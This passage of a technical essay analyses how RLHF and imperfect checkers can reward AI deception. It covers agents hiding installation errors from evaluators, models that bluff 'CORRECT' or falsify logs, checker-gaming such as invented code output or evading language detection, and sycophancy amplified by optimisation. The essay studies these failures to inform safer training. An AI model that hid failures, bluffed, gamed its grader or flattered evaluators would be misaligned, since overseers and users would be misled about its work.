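The theorem classifies the ways in which a policy that looks best can fail to be best, but it doesn't predict how often that happens or how much worse the chosen policy is. A false impression also doesn't always mean that training chose badly. In other examples from the same paper, RLHF selects the best action even though the evaluator overrates it, or selects a poor action that the evaluator underrates.

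Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, their mistakes would cancel out and J_obs would equal J. Facing an agent that always hides errors, such an evaluator would read a silent log after the drivers as certain failure and would correctly value the plan at 3. The harm comes from the evaluator's beliefs staying the same while the policy changes. A reward model could prolong this harm because it continues to reflect the beliefs evaluators held when they made their comparisons, even if they have since learned how the agent behaves.

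### Correcting for the evaluator's belief

Since the evaluator's values are sound, developers who knew what the evaluator saw and believed could try to infer those values from the evaluator's choices. They would look for a return function whose average over the evaluator's belief explains the choices.

This works in the NumPy task. Other logs that the evaluator reads correctly give the value of stopping after Python, which we can set to 0. The trusting evaluator values the silent log at 4.5 and gives a silent success a 90% chance, so that success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. The sceptical evaluator makes the opposite mistake, valuing the same log at 0.5 and giving a silent success a 10% chance, but this leads to the same true value, 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

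In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so a learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. Both are actually worth 10. But if the evaluator thinks them equally likely, values of 20 for success with errors suppressed and 0 for success without would explain every choice just as well. A learner that adopted those values would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's belief.

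In general, feedback determines the true return up to a constant and a remainder that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity:

> ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Here ker B is the set of changes to the return function that leave the evaluator's averages unchanged, and im Γ is the set of return functions that are sums of rewards for individual states. If only the zero function belongs to both, the true return can be recovered. This can happen even when the evaluator confuses some events. In one example, two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, and the delay before the next informative observation is enough to tell their values apart.

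Random errors do less damage than fixed blind spots. Lang and colleagues give an example with two actions, worth −1 and 2, and an evaluator who mistakes one for the other a third of the time. The evaluator allows for this error, so they value what looks like the worse action at 0 on average and what looks like the better one at 1. They still prefer the better action, but only in about 58% of comparisons, compared with 95% if they could see clearly. A learner given the error rate can recover the full difference of 3 between the actions' values without being told what the evaluator saw in each comparison.

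Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of the installation tasks, using 28 pairs of sequences and a simulated evaluator whose exact beliefs and choice probabilities were given to the learner. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best plan in any version. The corrected method found it in three, but in the fourth, the CUDA task with even odds, its plan still hid errors. The theory also predicts leftover ambiguity for the CUDA task with long odds, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The theory therefore explains only the two successes in the NumPy task. The experiment is a fair demonstration that the mathematics works, but only in a setting with a handful of states and an evaluator whose beliefs the learner knows.

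Correcting for the belief can also make things worse. Suppose two actions are equally bad and look the same, and a third is better and looks different. Ordinary RLHF trains the policy to choose the third, because confusing the two bad actions does no harm. With the correction, the feedback determines only the average value of the two bad actions, so the learned reward might be very high for one and very low for the other. The policy would then be trained to choose the bad action with the high reward.

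Developers can't know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. The correction is most fragile when the evaluator thinks the truth is unlikely. Suppose the developers put the sceptical evaluator's trust in a silent NumPy log at 20% instead of 10%. They would then value a silent success at 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, half its true value of 5. If they put the trusting evaluator's confidence at 80% instead of 90%, they would get 5.6, which is much closer.

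### Beliefs about features

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't hold a probability for every sequence of states a computer might pass through. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. Each feature has a true strength in each piece of work. The evaluator has a belief about that strength and assigns the feature a value. The true return is the sum of each feature's value times its true strength, while the evaluator's feedback is the same sum calculated with the believed strengths.

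This covers evaluators who see everything but misunderstand it. In one example, an evaluator reads four pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability among them. The feedback therefore doesn't reflect how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, so a learner could assign them a positive value and still match the feedback perfectly.

Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, solves the problem. Suppose valid code is worth 1 point and a vulnerability −5. The evaluator gives the code with the missed vulnerability 1 and the code with the noticed one −4. The learner can infer from this gap that a vulnerability lowers the score by 5, and can then lower the first score to −4 as well, even though the evaluator never corrects it. So the learner can still score code correctly when the evaluator misses some faults, if the evaluator catches the same kind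 of fault elsewhere.

However, the learner has to know that the vulnerability exists and that the evaluator overlooked it. To apply this to lying, developers would need a way to detect lies and a model of which lies evaluators believe. With a good detector, they could penalise lies directly, without modelling anyone's beliefs. The evaluator would still add a measure of how bad a given kind of lie is compared with other faults.

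Lang and Forré allow the developers' model of the evaluator to be wrong, as long as it can represent every combination of true return and feedback that the correct model could produce. They call this covering. A covering model recovers the true return if it also leaves no ambiguity. Meeting the first requirement can make the second harder to meet, because a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the correct one. A very flexible model will cover almost any evaluator, but may leave too much ambiguity to determine what the evaluator values.

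Prior knowledge can reduce the ambiguity. In an example based on the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The evaluator watches from below and can't see the height of the hand or the button. A model that allows any reward for pressing can't recover the true return, because it could reward pressing in one arrangement and punish it in the mirror image without changing the feedback. If the model assumes that mirrored and rotated scenes have the same value, the ambiguity disappears.

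For real evaluators, Lang and Forré propose adapting large pretrained models to supply both the features and the evaluator's beliefs about them. They draw on research that uses simple linear maps to translate a language model's internal activations into concepts people recognise. The paper is purely theoretical, so it is an open question whether such a model would cover a real person's beliefs.

### What the theory leaves out

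Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on what the agent does. This assumption excludes an agent that reports on its own work. Their example is an AI system that manages someone's savings and tells them the savings are growing when they aren't. The assumption also excludes the lie about the blender, since the evaluator's main evidence about the blender is the assistant's own answer.

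Self-reports probably strengthen the incentive to deceive. In the CUDA task, an agent can hide a failure only by keeping quiet. Suppose it could also write a false success message, and that this would be as bad as hiding the failure, at −6. An evaluator who gave the message an even chance of being true would value it at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. The same evaluator as before values silence at −3 and an open failure at −5, so the false message would beat silence as long as the evaluator gave it more than about a 19% chance of being true.

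*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) has some evidence on how models behave when they write the reports. The researchers gave versions of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded completing the task or being honest. An early checkpoint from reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other. A later checkpoint was far more sensitive to this belief, and broke the promise only 9% of the time when it believed honesty earned the reward. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a log. These models responded to what they believed about the grader, which isn't quite the same as exploiting a particular blind spot.

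Extending the framework to reports looks feasible. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the problem for evaluators who lack time to review everything an agent did, and lets what they see depend on the agent's actions as well as the state. Lang and Forré's set-up also allows this, though their worked examples are about stories, code and the robot hand.

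The theory also attributes every bad choice by the evaluator to a false belief or to chance, so it doesn't cover someone who notices a falsehood and likes the answer anyway. It assumes a single evaluator whose values never change. As *RLHS* (2025) points out, it also leaves out what happens to users after the conversation, when they act on what they were told. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the evaluator optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

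The theorem describes policies that are fully optimal for the learned return. Real training uses limited data and stops before reaching that optimum, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so a model may learn only some of the behaviour that G_obs rewards.

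## What happens when truthful answers are punished by mistake

Evaluators sometimes mark down a truthful answer because they don't believe it, can't confirm it or dislike its hedging. Whether this teaches a model to lie depends on how the same evaluators treat lies.

### Comparing approval rates

If an evaluator makes mistakes at random, honesty earns more approval than lying whenever the detection rate, q, is higher than the false-alarm rate, f. An evaluator who wrongly rejects half of all truthful answers still favours honesty if they reject 60% of lies, because they approve 50% of truthful answers and only 40% of lies. An evaluator who rejects 5% of truthful answers favours lying if they catch only 3% of lies.

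An average over many questions can hide the ones where lying is rewarded. Suppose an evaluator judges answers to 100 questions and holds a false belief about five of them. They approve the truth and reject any lie on the other 95, but on those five they reject the truth and approve the lie that matches their belief. On average, q is 0.95 and f is 0.05, so J is 0.9, which makes the evaluator look very good. A second evaluator has no false beliefs but gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of answers, so their q, f and J are the same.

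| Policy | Approvals from the evaluator with false beliefs | Average approvals from the evaluator with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth on every question | 95 | 95 |
| Lie on every question | 5 | 5 |
| Lie on the five questions and tell the truth on the rest | 100 | 90.5 |

J measures the gap between the first two rows, which is the same for both evaluators. But a policy does best with the first evaluator by saying what that evaluator believes, and with the second by answering every question honestly.

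To gain all five extra approvals without losing others, the policy has to distinguish the five questions from the rest. Suppose they are all about nutrition, and the policy can't distinguish them from other nutrition questions. If there are eight nutrition questions, lying on all of them gains five approvals and loses three, for a total of 97. If there are 20, it gains five and loses 15, and the total drops to 85. So lying increases total approvals when the evaluator is wrong about more than half of the questions that the policy can't distinguish from one another.

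### Random errors

Most research on wrongly rejected answers uses automatic checkers that mark whether maths and code are correct. It involves neither human evaluators nor lies, so the effects could be quite a bit larger or smaller when people judge honesty.

Rad and colleagues derived their result about J by following the probability that a model gives a wrong answer, which we can call w. Once GRPO has divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, a right answer scores J/σ more than a wrong one on average. For a learning rate η, this gives

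> dw/dt = −η · (J / σ) · w²(1 − w)²

One factor of w(1 − w) reflects how often the model produces both kinds of answer, so that training can compare them. The other comes from converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability. Learning reverses at J = 0 because J is the only term that can change sign. If w is exactly 1, the equation gives no change, so a model that never produces a right answer can't learn to produce one from any checker's feedback.

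Wrongly rejecting right answers slows learning late in training. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time. If it rejects even a few, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t, so cutting it by a further factor of 100 takes 100 times as long instead of ten times. Without wrong rejections, nearly every answer in a good model's group earns the same reward, so σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is tiny. Dividing by σ then greatly magnifies the penalty for a rare rejected mistake. When right answers also get rejected, σ stays well above zero and the penalty is magnified far less.

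In this theory, random errors with J above zero affect how fast the model learns but not its final result, though only if training has no time limit and no KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi note that under a KL penalty the model settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so longer training alone might not make up the loss. They also report coding experiments by Rad and colleagues in which a model trained without errors reached 20.8% accuracy. At J = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong acceptances.

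Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the loss at different error rates. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and inverted all the test results for each group of answers with a set probability. Average scores late in training stayed within one percentage point of the error-free result at the tested rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The confidence intervals are wider than these differences. At 20%, for example, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At error rates of 40% and above, scores dropped substantially.

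Inverting the results for a whole group of answers exactly reverses the group's advantages. If this happens with probability e, the average advantage is (1 − 2e) times the correct one, so it keeps the correct sign as long as e is below one half. Errors in individual answers or tests can scramble the ranking within a group, and seem to do more harm. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 with whole groups inverted, 0.864 with all the results for individual answers inverted, and 0.854 with single test results inverted, compared with 0.900 without errors. Some of these figures come from only two runs.

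Plesner and colleagues also tested a grid of unequal error rates, but the results can't show whether rejecting right answers is worse than accepting wrong ones. For each group of answers, they made one random draw to decide whether passes became fails and another to decide whether fails became passes. If both happened, the group's rewards were reversed. If only one happened, all the answers got the same reward and the model learned nothing from that group. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the training signal unchanged, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting.

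These errors were new each time the model was given a problem, and Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments don't represent a checker's persistent blind spots. An experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), which Gupta and Joshi describe, comes closer to the evaluator with false beliefs. It reversed the rewards for whole questions, so that only wrong answers to them earned a reward. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% without errors. With 50% reversed, it didn't learn. This fits the nutrition example, presumably because nothing about a question showed whether its rewards would be reversed. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so the arithmetic doesn't fully predict how a real model will respond.

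### Errors that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that a model could learn to trigger or avoid. They trained two small models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, to add and subtract decimals. With an accurate checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then built one fault at a time into the checker. The title refers to three possible results: in a delay, the model reaches about the same accuracy later; in a plateau, it improves but stops short of that accuracy; and in a collapse, it gets worse.

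| Fault in the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in a common mathematical format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

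Wrong rejections did little lasting harm, even when the checker rejected nearly every right answer at first, because the models learned to avoid being rejected. When the checker rejected answers in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model inserted repeated English words, which caused the language-detection software to misidentify the language.

The effect of wrong acceptances depended on which habit they rewarded. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote some code and invented the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by averaging the advantages an accurate checker would have given to all the answers that contain a trigger. Common triggers with a negative average tended to cause collapse, and those with a positive average tended to cause a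 plateau.

The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models did. The models reached a plateau when the checker accepted near misses both above and below the right number. They did worse when it accepted near misses on only one side, even though it then accepted fewer wrong answers.

These experiments don't show that punishing truthful answers is harmless, because the model could always give the right number in another form that the checker accepted. An evaluator who is convinced that the blender can run for half an hour may reject the truth however the assistant phrases it, and will accept the matching lie. Egashira and colleagues tested wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately, but a false belief causes both on the same question. J is then −1, so training favours the lie. If the evaluator rejects every answer on some topic, no answer scores better than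 another, and the model learns nothing from those questions. Egashira and colleagues say that training on such a topic can at best plateau.

The experiments with injected faults may also exaggerate how readily a model exploits the errors of a real checker. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on Python problems. Some copies were trained with the problems' usual tests, which always accept the same wrong programs, and others with a much larger set of tests. In the main experiment, training scores were 8.37 points higher with the usual tests, but the models trained on them did only 0.20 points worse on new problems. Before training, the models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of such programs didn't grow over 400 training steps. Zhang found no sign that the models had learned a general way to fool the tests, although longer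 training or larger models might give a different result.

A weak judge model did more damage. Plesner and colleagues had language models predict whether each program would pass its tests and used the predictions as rewards. The model in training reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, but only 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, it then got worse while the judge's scores rose. Both judges correctly recognised over 90% of passing results, so wrong rejections probably weren't the main cause of the damage, but one run per judge is too few to be sure.

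### When the truth needs a proof

A truthful answer can also lose reward because the model fails to prove it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied models that must say whether a short program is correct. A model can answer BUGGY and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can test, or it can answer CORRECT, which no set of tests can fully confirm. The model receives a reward of b for CORRECT without any check, and r for BUGGY if the checker accepts the evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov call it a bluff when a model answers CORRECT for a program that has a bug. People could create the same incentive by approving any report that all is well but demanding proof of a fault.

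Let p be the rate at which the checker accepts the model's evidence for bugs that really exist. On a buggy program, a bluff always earns b, while an honest verdict earns pr on average. Now take a GRPO group of n answers, of which k are bluffs. The average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr) / n, and subtracting it gives

> expected advantage of a bluff = ((n − k) / n) · (b − pr)
>
> expected advantage of an honest verdict = (k / n) · (pr − b)

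Whatever the mixture of answers, the update favours honesty if pr is greater than b, or equivalently if

> pr/b > 1

One of the models had p = 0.77. If a proven honest verdict and a bluff earn the same reward, r/b is 1 and pr/b is 0.77, so training favours bluffing. If r/b is 1.5, pr/b is 1.155 and training favours honesty. The break-even point is r/b = 1/0.77, where the reward for a proven honest verdict is about 30% larger than the reward for a bluff.

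Comparing q with f gives the same result when the two payments are equal. The checker never catches a bluff, so q is 0. It withholds the reward from 23% of honest verdicts, so f is 0.23 and J is −0.23. Raising r makes up for the negative J. In those cases, the program does have a bug that the model's input doesn't reveal, so the checker isn't wrong about the evidence.

This derivation uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by it would lower the break-even point for this model to about r = b.

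The researchers tested the condition with two code models, logic puzzles and school maths problems. In the puzzles, the model answers whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. It earns b for answering yes without a valid proof, and r for answering no and correctly listing everything that does follow. The researchers classed a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where it could have bluffed, and as surviving if it did so in at least 60%.

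Across seven combinations of task and model, no run ended in collapse when pr/b was above 1, where p is the rate before training. Runs well below 1 collapsed, except in one combination where the only run below 1 had an unclear result. Most of the boundaries are based on one or two runs. For the code models, the experiments show only that the boundary is between 0.95 and 2.

In the maths problems, the guaranteed score was 0 points for "I don't know", while a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer lost λ points. The condition for answering to score better on average then becomes λ < p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that an answer is right. The limit was about 2.3 for the model tested, which was right 70% of the time when it answered. With a much heavier penalty, the model learned to claim ignorance even of problems it could have solved. Rewarding admissions of ignorance can therefore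 also produce dishonesty if the penalty for wrong answers is too high.

### The pull from other questions

The condition pr/b > 1 leaves out programs that have no bug. On those, CORRECT is the right answer and training reinforces it, which also makes the model more likely to say CORRECT about buggy programs. With this pull included, the condition for honesty to rise at a given training step becomes

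> p̃ · r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o · c) / (W_t · b)

W_t measures how uncertain the model's verdicts are on the buggy programs, and W_o measures the same for the correct ones. Each is a sum of h(1 − h) over the programs in that class, where h is the probability that the model answers BUGGY. The amount c is the reward for a right verdict on a correct program minus the reward for a wrong one. The coupling s is how strongly an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. The rate p̃ is the success rate p weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts.

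κ is 1 when the model is equally undecided about both classes, c equals b, and s is 1. An honest verdict must then earn, on average, twice as much as a bluff before honesty begins to rise. As the model settles on CORRECT for the correct programs, W_o shrinks, which lowers κ. The formula assumes that each training step is small and uses averages in place of the links between individual programs.

It predicts that honesty will fall and then recover when pr/b is only slightly above 1. In the puzzle runs with pr/b at 1.07 and 1.25, the share of honest verdicts fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%. For the code models at 1.25, the share fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the reward was too low.

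One run left correct programs out of the training. After ten steps the model recognised 92% of buggy programs, compared with 26% when training included both correct and buggy programs. But after 30 steps it also called every correct program buggy.

### Why the reason for rejection matters

A checker gives the model a reason to produce better evidence. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared it with a lottery that gave each honest verdict a reward of r with probability equal to the starting value of p. Both methods give the same expected reward at the start of training, but the lottery's reward doesn't depend on the quality of the evidence.

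In the puzzle runs with p = 0.77 and pr/b = 0.95, bluffing earned slightly more reward than an honest verdict at first. Honesty fell sharply in all four models trained with the checker, to between 6% and 48%. Meanwhile, their success rate on the proofs they attempted rose to 0.86 or 0.87. At that rate an honest verdict earned more reward than a bluff, and their honesty recovered to between 68% and 85%. Honesty collapsed in all the models trained with the lottery. Over nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, honesty survived in five runs with the checker and in none with the lottery.

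Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model has to get better at proving the truth before it stops trying. At pr/b = 0.93, one of two runs with the checker survived, and at 0.80 none did. For three runs on harder puzzles at 0.92, a model of the race fitted to other runs predicted that each had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None recovered, but they ended between 20% and 47% honest, compared with almost zero under the lottery.

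So consistent rejections of the truth are sometimes better than random ones. If an evaluator always demands evidence, a policy can learn to provide it, just as it can learn the format a checker requires, but it can't learn to avoid random rejections. Consistency helps only if the evaluator would accept some truthful answer, which won't happen if they have already settled on a false one.

Raising r indefinitely isn't safe either. Training on either kind of program also affects the model's verdicts on the other, so a large enough reward for BUGGY leads the model to give that verdict on correct programs too. The measured couplings imply that this happens above a pr/b of about 2.2 for the code models. At 2, they recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 steps, close to the 80% and 74% from before training. At 3, they recognised 45% and 52% of correct programs but 93% and 87% of buggy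 ones, so scores on buggy programs alone would not have revealed the problem.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous payment and cutting it once the model has become better at proving its verdicts. They tested this on the harder puzzles by first training a model with rewards for valid proofs only, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then cut the payment to a ratio at which the original model had a pr/b of 0.92, and the trained model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The original model, trained at that ratio from the start, fell as low as 4% honest.

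They also checked whether the collapsed models were giving deceptive answers or had lost the ability to solve the puzzles. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to one model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. In the ten collapsed versions of that model, the same classifier still ranked a random puzzle of one kind above a random puzzle of the other 92% to 99% of the time. So these versions still represented the difference but no longer reported it. All these results come from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps, and no person judged the answers.

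### Rechecking rejected answers

An obvious remedy for truthful answers being punished by mistake is to have a second judge recheck rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers rejected by automatic checkers, which found that 38.5% were correct. The checkers had often rejected these because of differences in notation or formatting.

An appeal can also do harm by rescuing wrong answers. Suppose the second judge overturns a share u of the rejections of truthful answers and a share v of the rejections of lies. The false-alarm rate falls by uf, but the detection rate falls by vq, so J changes by

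> uf − vq

If the first judge has q = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a second judge that restores 90% of the rejected truths adds 0.09 to J. But letting through more than about 11% of the rejected lies would cancel that gain. A better first judge requires a more selective second judge.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested appeals on maths problems. A rule-based checker marked the answers first, and a small language model rechecked some of the answers the checker had rejected. In one version, a successful appeal changed the reward. In the other, the researchers used the appeals to estimate f and then corrected the training update. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on six tests.

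| Model in training | Checker alone | Language model as sole judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Appeals alone beat the checker for only one of the four models, but with the correction they beat it for all four, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The poor results with a language model as the sole judge suggest that appeals may have caused too many wrong answers to be accepted, but Cai and colleagues don't establish the reason. An earlier study by Xu and colleagues (2025) had more success with appeals alone. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points, with each training step taking about 6% longer.

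The correction gives each accepted answer a weight of f and each rejected answer a weight of f − 1, then trains the model in proportion to these weights. The average weight for a right answer is

> (1 − f) · f + f · (f − 1) = 0

and for a wrong answer it is

> (1 − q) · f + q · (f − 1) = −(q − f) = −J

Right answers therefore get no push on average and wrong ones get pushed down, even though the checker rejects some right answers. The formula needs only f, which can be estimated from appeals. It assumes that f and q are the same for every question and answer.

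Cai and colleagues also tested a case that breaks this assumption, using a checker that wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Without a correction, the share of problems the model solved fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. With the correction, it rose to 31.9%. The fall conflicts with the idea that wrong rejections only slow learning, although the checker also accepted 20% of wrong answers. Still, the checker was more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one in every format, so J was always positive.

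The correction can't help on questions where J is negative. For the evaluator with five false beliefs, f averages 0.05. On those five questions, the rejected truth gets a weight of −0.95 and the accepted lie gets +0.05, so training still favours the lie. Gupta and Joshi report a similar failure in a study by Zhu and Kang (2026), where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes. The correction didn't work there even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

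Appeals can help with false beliefs only if the second judge doesn't share them. If a well-informed judge approved every truthful answer that the evaluator had rejected on the five questions, truthful answers would get 100 approvals, but so would answers that match the evaluator's false beliefs, because nobody appeals against an approved lie. If the judge rechecked only some of the rejected answers, lying would still get more approvals. Honesty would get more approvals on those questions only if someone also rechecked the answers that the evaluator approved.

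## How optimisation amplifies a small bias

A false belief that evaluators hold firmly can reverse the reward on a question. Evaluators may instead lean only slightly towards a false answer, perhaps because it agrees with the user. Preference training can turn that lean into a large change in behaviour, because it pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest rather than teaching it to match the evaluators' mixture of choices.

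Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. An agreeing answer may be a lie or an error, but the mathematics is the same for both.

### From choices to reward tilt

Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that the blender can surely run for half an hour. The assistant can agree or correct the customer, and 60% of evaluators prefer the answer that agrees. To measure such a bias when there are many possible answers, Shapira and colleagues take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer and average the log-odds that evaluators choose the agreeing one:

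> B = average of log [P(agreeing answer chosen) / P(correcting answer chosen)]

The average weights each answer by how often the base policy (the model before preference training) would write it. The blender example has only one pair, so B = log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405.

By their Theorem 4, a reward model with unlimited data and capacity scores agreeing answers B points higher on average than correcting ones, provided evaluators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. This difference is called the reward tilt.

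B can be negative even when evaluators choose agreeing answers most of the time. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of being chosen, but the tenth is so grovelling that it has only a 1% chance. Evaluators then choose agreeing answers in 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09, because the tenth answer lowers B more than the other nine raise it.

Real choices don't fit the formula exactly. Theorem 5 shows that the tilt is still at least

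> B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices between agreeing and correcting answers, and all the real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, a B of 0.405 guarantees a tilt of at least 0.18. With an average error of five points, it guarantees nothing. The paper includes an example in which evaluators' preferences run in a circle, so no set of scores can fit them. There B is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers slightly lower on average.

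Collecting data from both sides of a debate doesn't remove the bias. Evaluators who favour agreement will choose an answer supporting a tax when the user supports the tax, and an answer opposing it when the user does. The reward model can learn to reward agreement from both choices.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person will tend to choose an answer that repeats their misconception. They didn't test this, but it is consistent with Chatbot Arena voters' strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to biases that come from evaluators' shared working conditions.

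### From reward to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues write the best policy under a KL penalty as

> new probability = old probability × e^(β · r) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(β · r) over the base policy's answers. Their β measures the strength of optimisation. It is one divided by the penalty coefficient that Rafailov and colleagues call β, so here a larger β means a weaker penalty and a bigger change.

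In the blender example, the agreeing answer scores 0.405 points higher than the correction, so each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^0.405, or 1.5. The table shows how often the trained policy agrees for two base policies.

| β | Base policy agrees 20% of the time | Base policy agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 65% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 94% | 37% |
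| 20 | 99.9% | 97% |

By β = 10, the first policy agrees with the customer 94% of the time, although only 60% of evaluators preferred that answer.

Theorem 1 gives the general rule. Let g be any measure of behaviour, such as 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. The new average of g is the old average of g · e^(β · r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives

> change in g = Cov(g, e^(β · r)) / Z

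The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with a high g also tend to have a high e^(β · r). Agreement therefore rises when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring answers that the base policy already writes. When g is 0 or 1, the rule becomes

> change = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the base policy's answers that agree, m₁ is the average of e^(β · r) over those answers, and m₀ is the same average over the corrections.

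The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy nearly always gives the same answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy that stays confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes is largely unaffected. The right-hand column of the table supports this only when optimisation is weak. The odds grow by the same factor wherever they start, so confidence delays the change but does not prevent it.

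When β is small, e^(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, and the change is roughly β · p(1 − p) times the tilt. For the first base policy at β = 1, this approximation gives a rise of 6.5 percentage points, and the true rise is 7.3. Under weak optimisation, agreement rises on a prompt if agreeing answers score higher on average. Theorem 2 extends this to a whole set of prompts by averaging the covariance between g and r, but it gives no bound on how small β has to be.

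Strong optimisation can make one kind of answer more common even when its average reward is lower. Suppose every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99 in 100 score 0, but one in 100 is an unusually persuasive lie and scores 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.03, so weak optimisation reduces agreement. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 10% of the time at β = 1 and 15% at β = 2. As β rises, the exponential gives more weight to the rare high scores, and agreement reaches 51% at β = 3 and 98% at β = 5. A developer who tested only the policy at β = 1 would think that training had made the model more honest.

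The reversal can also favour honest answers. In the paper's worked example, agreeing answers score higher on average, but a few corrections have very high scores, and strong optimisation favours those.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy on it. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In the blender example, the answer they keep agrees with the customer unless all N answers are corrections, which gives a probability of

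> 1 − (1 − p)^N

A base policy that agrees 20% of the time then agrees in 36% of cases with N = 2, 59% with N = 4, 83% with N = 8 and 97% with N = 16. With N = 32, even a base policy that agrees only 1% of the time then agrees in more than a quarter of cases. When there are only two possible answers, the size of the bias makes no difference, because selection depends only on which answer scores higher. Evaluators who prefer agreement by 51% to 49% have the same effect as those who prefer it by 90% to 10%, provided the reward model ranks the two answers as they do.

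With many possible answers, Theorem 3 gives the change as

> change in g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. (This assumes that no two sampled answers tie for the highest score, so it doesn't apply directly to the two-answer example.) Suppose N is 32. An answer that outscores 99% of the others then has a U^31 of 0.73, while for an answer in the middle it is less than a billionth. As with a large β, the outcome depends almost entirely on which kind of answer gets the highest scores.

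### Tilt in real reward models

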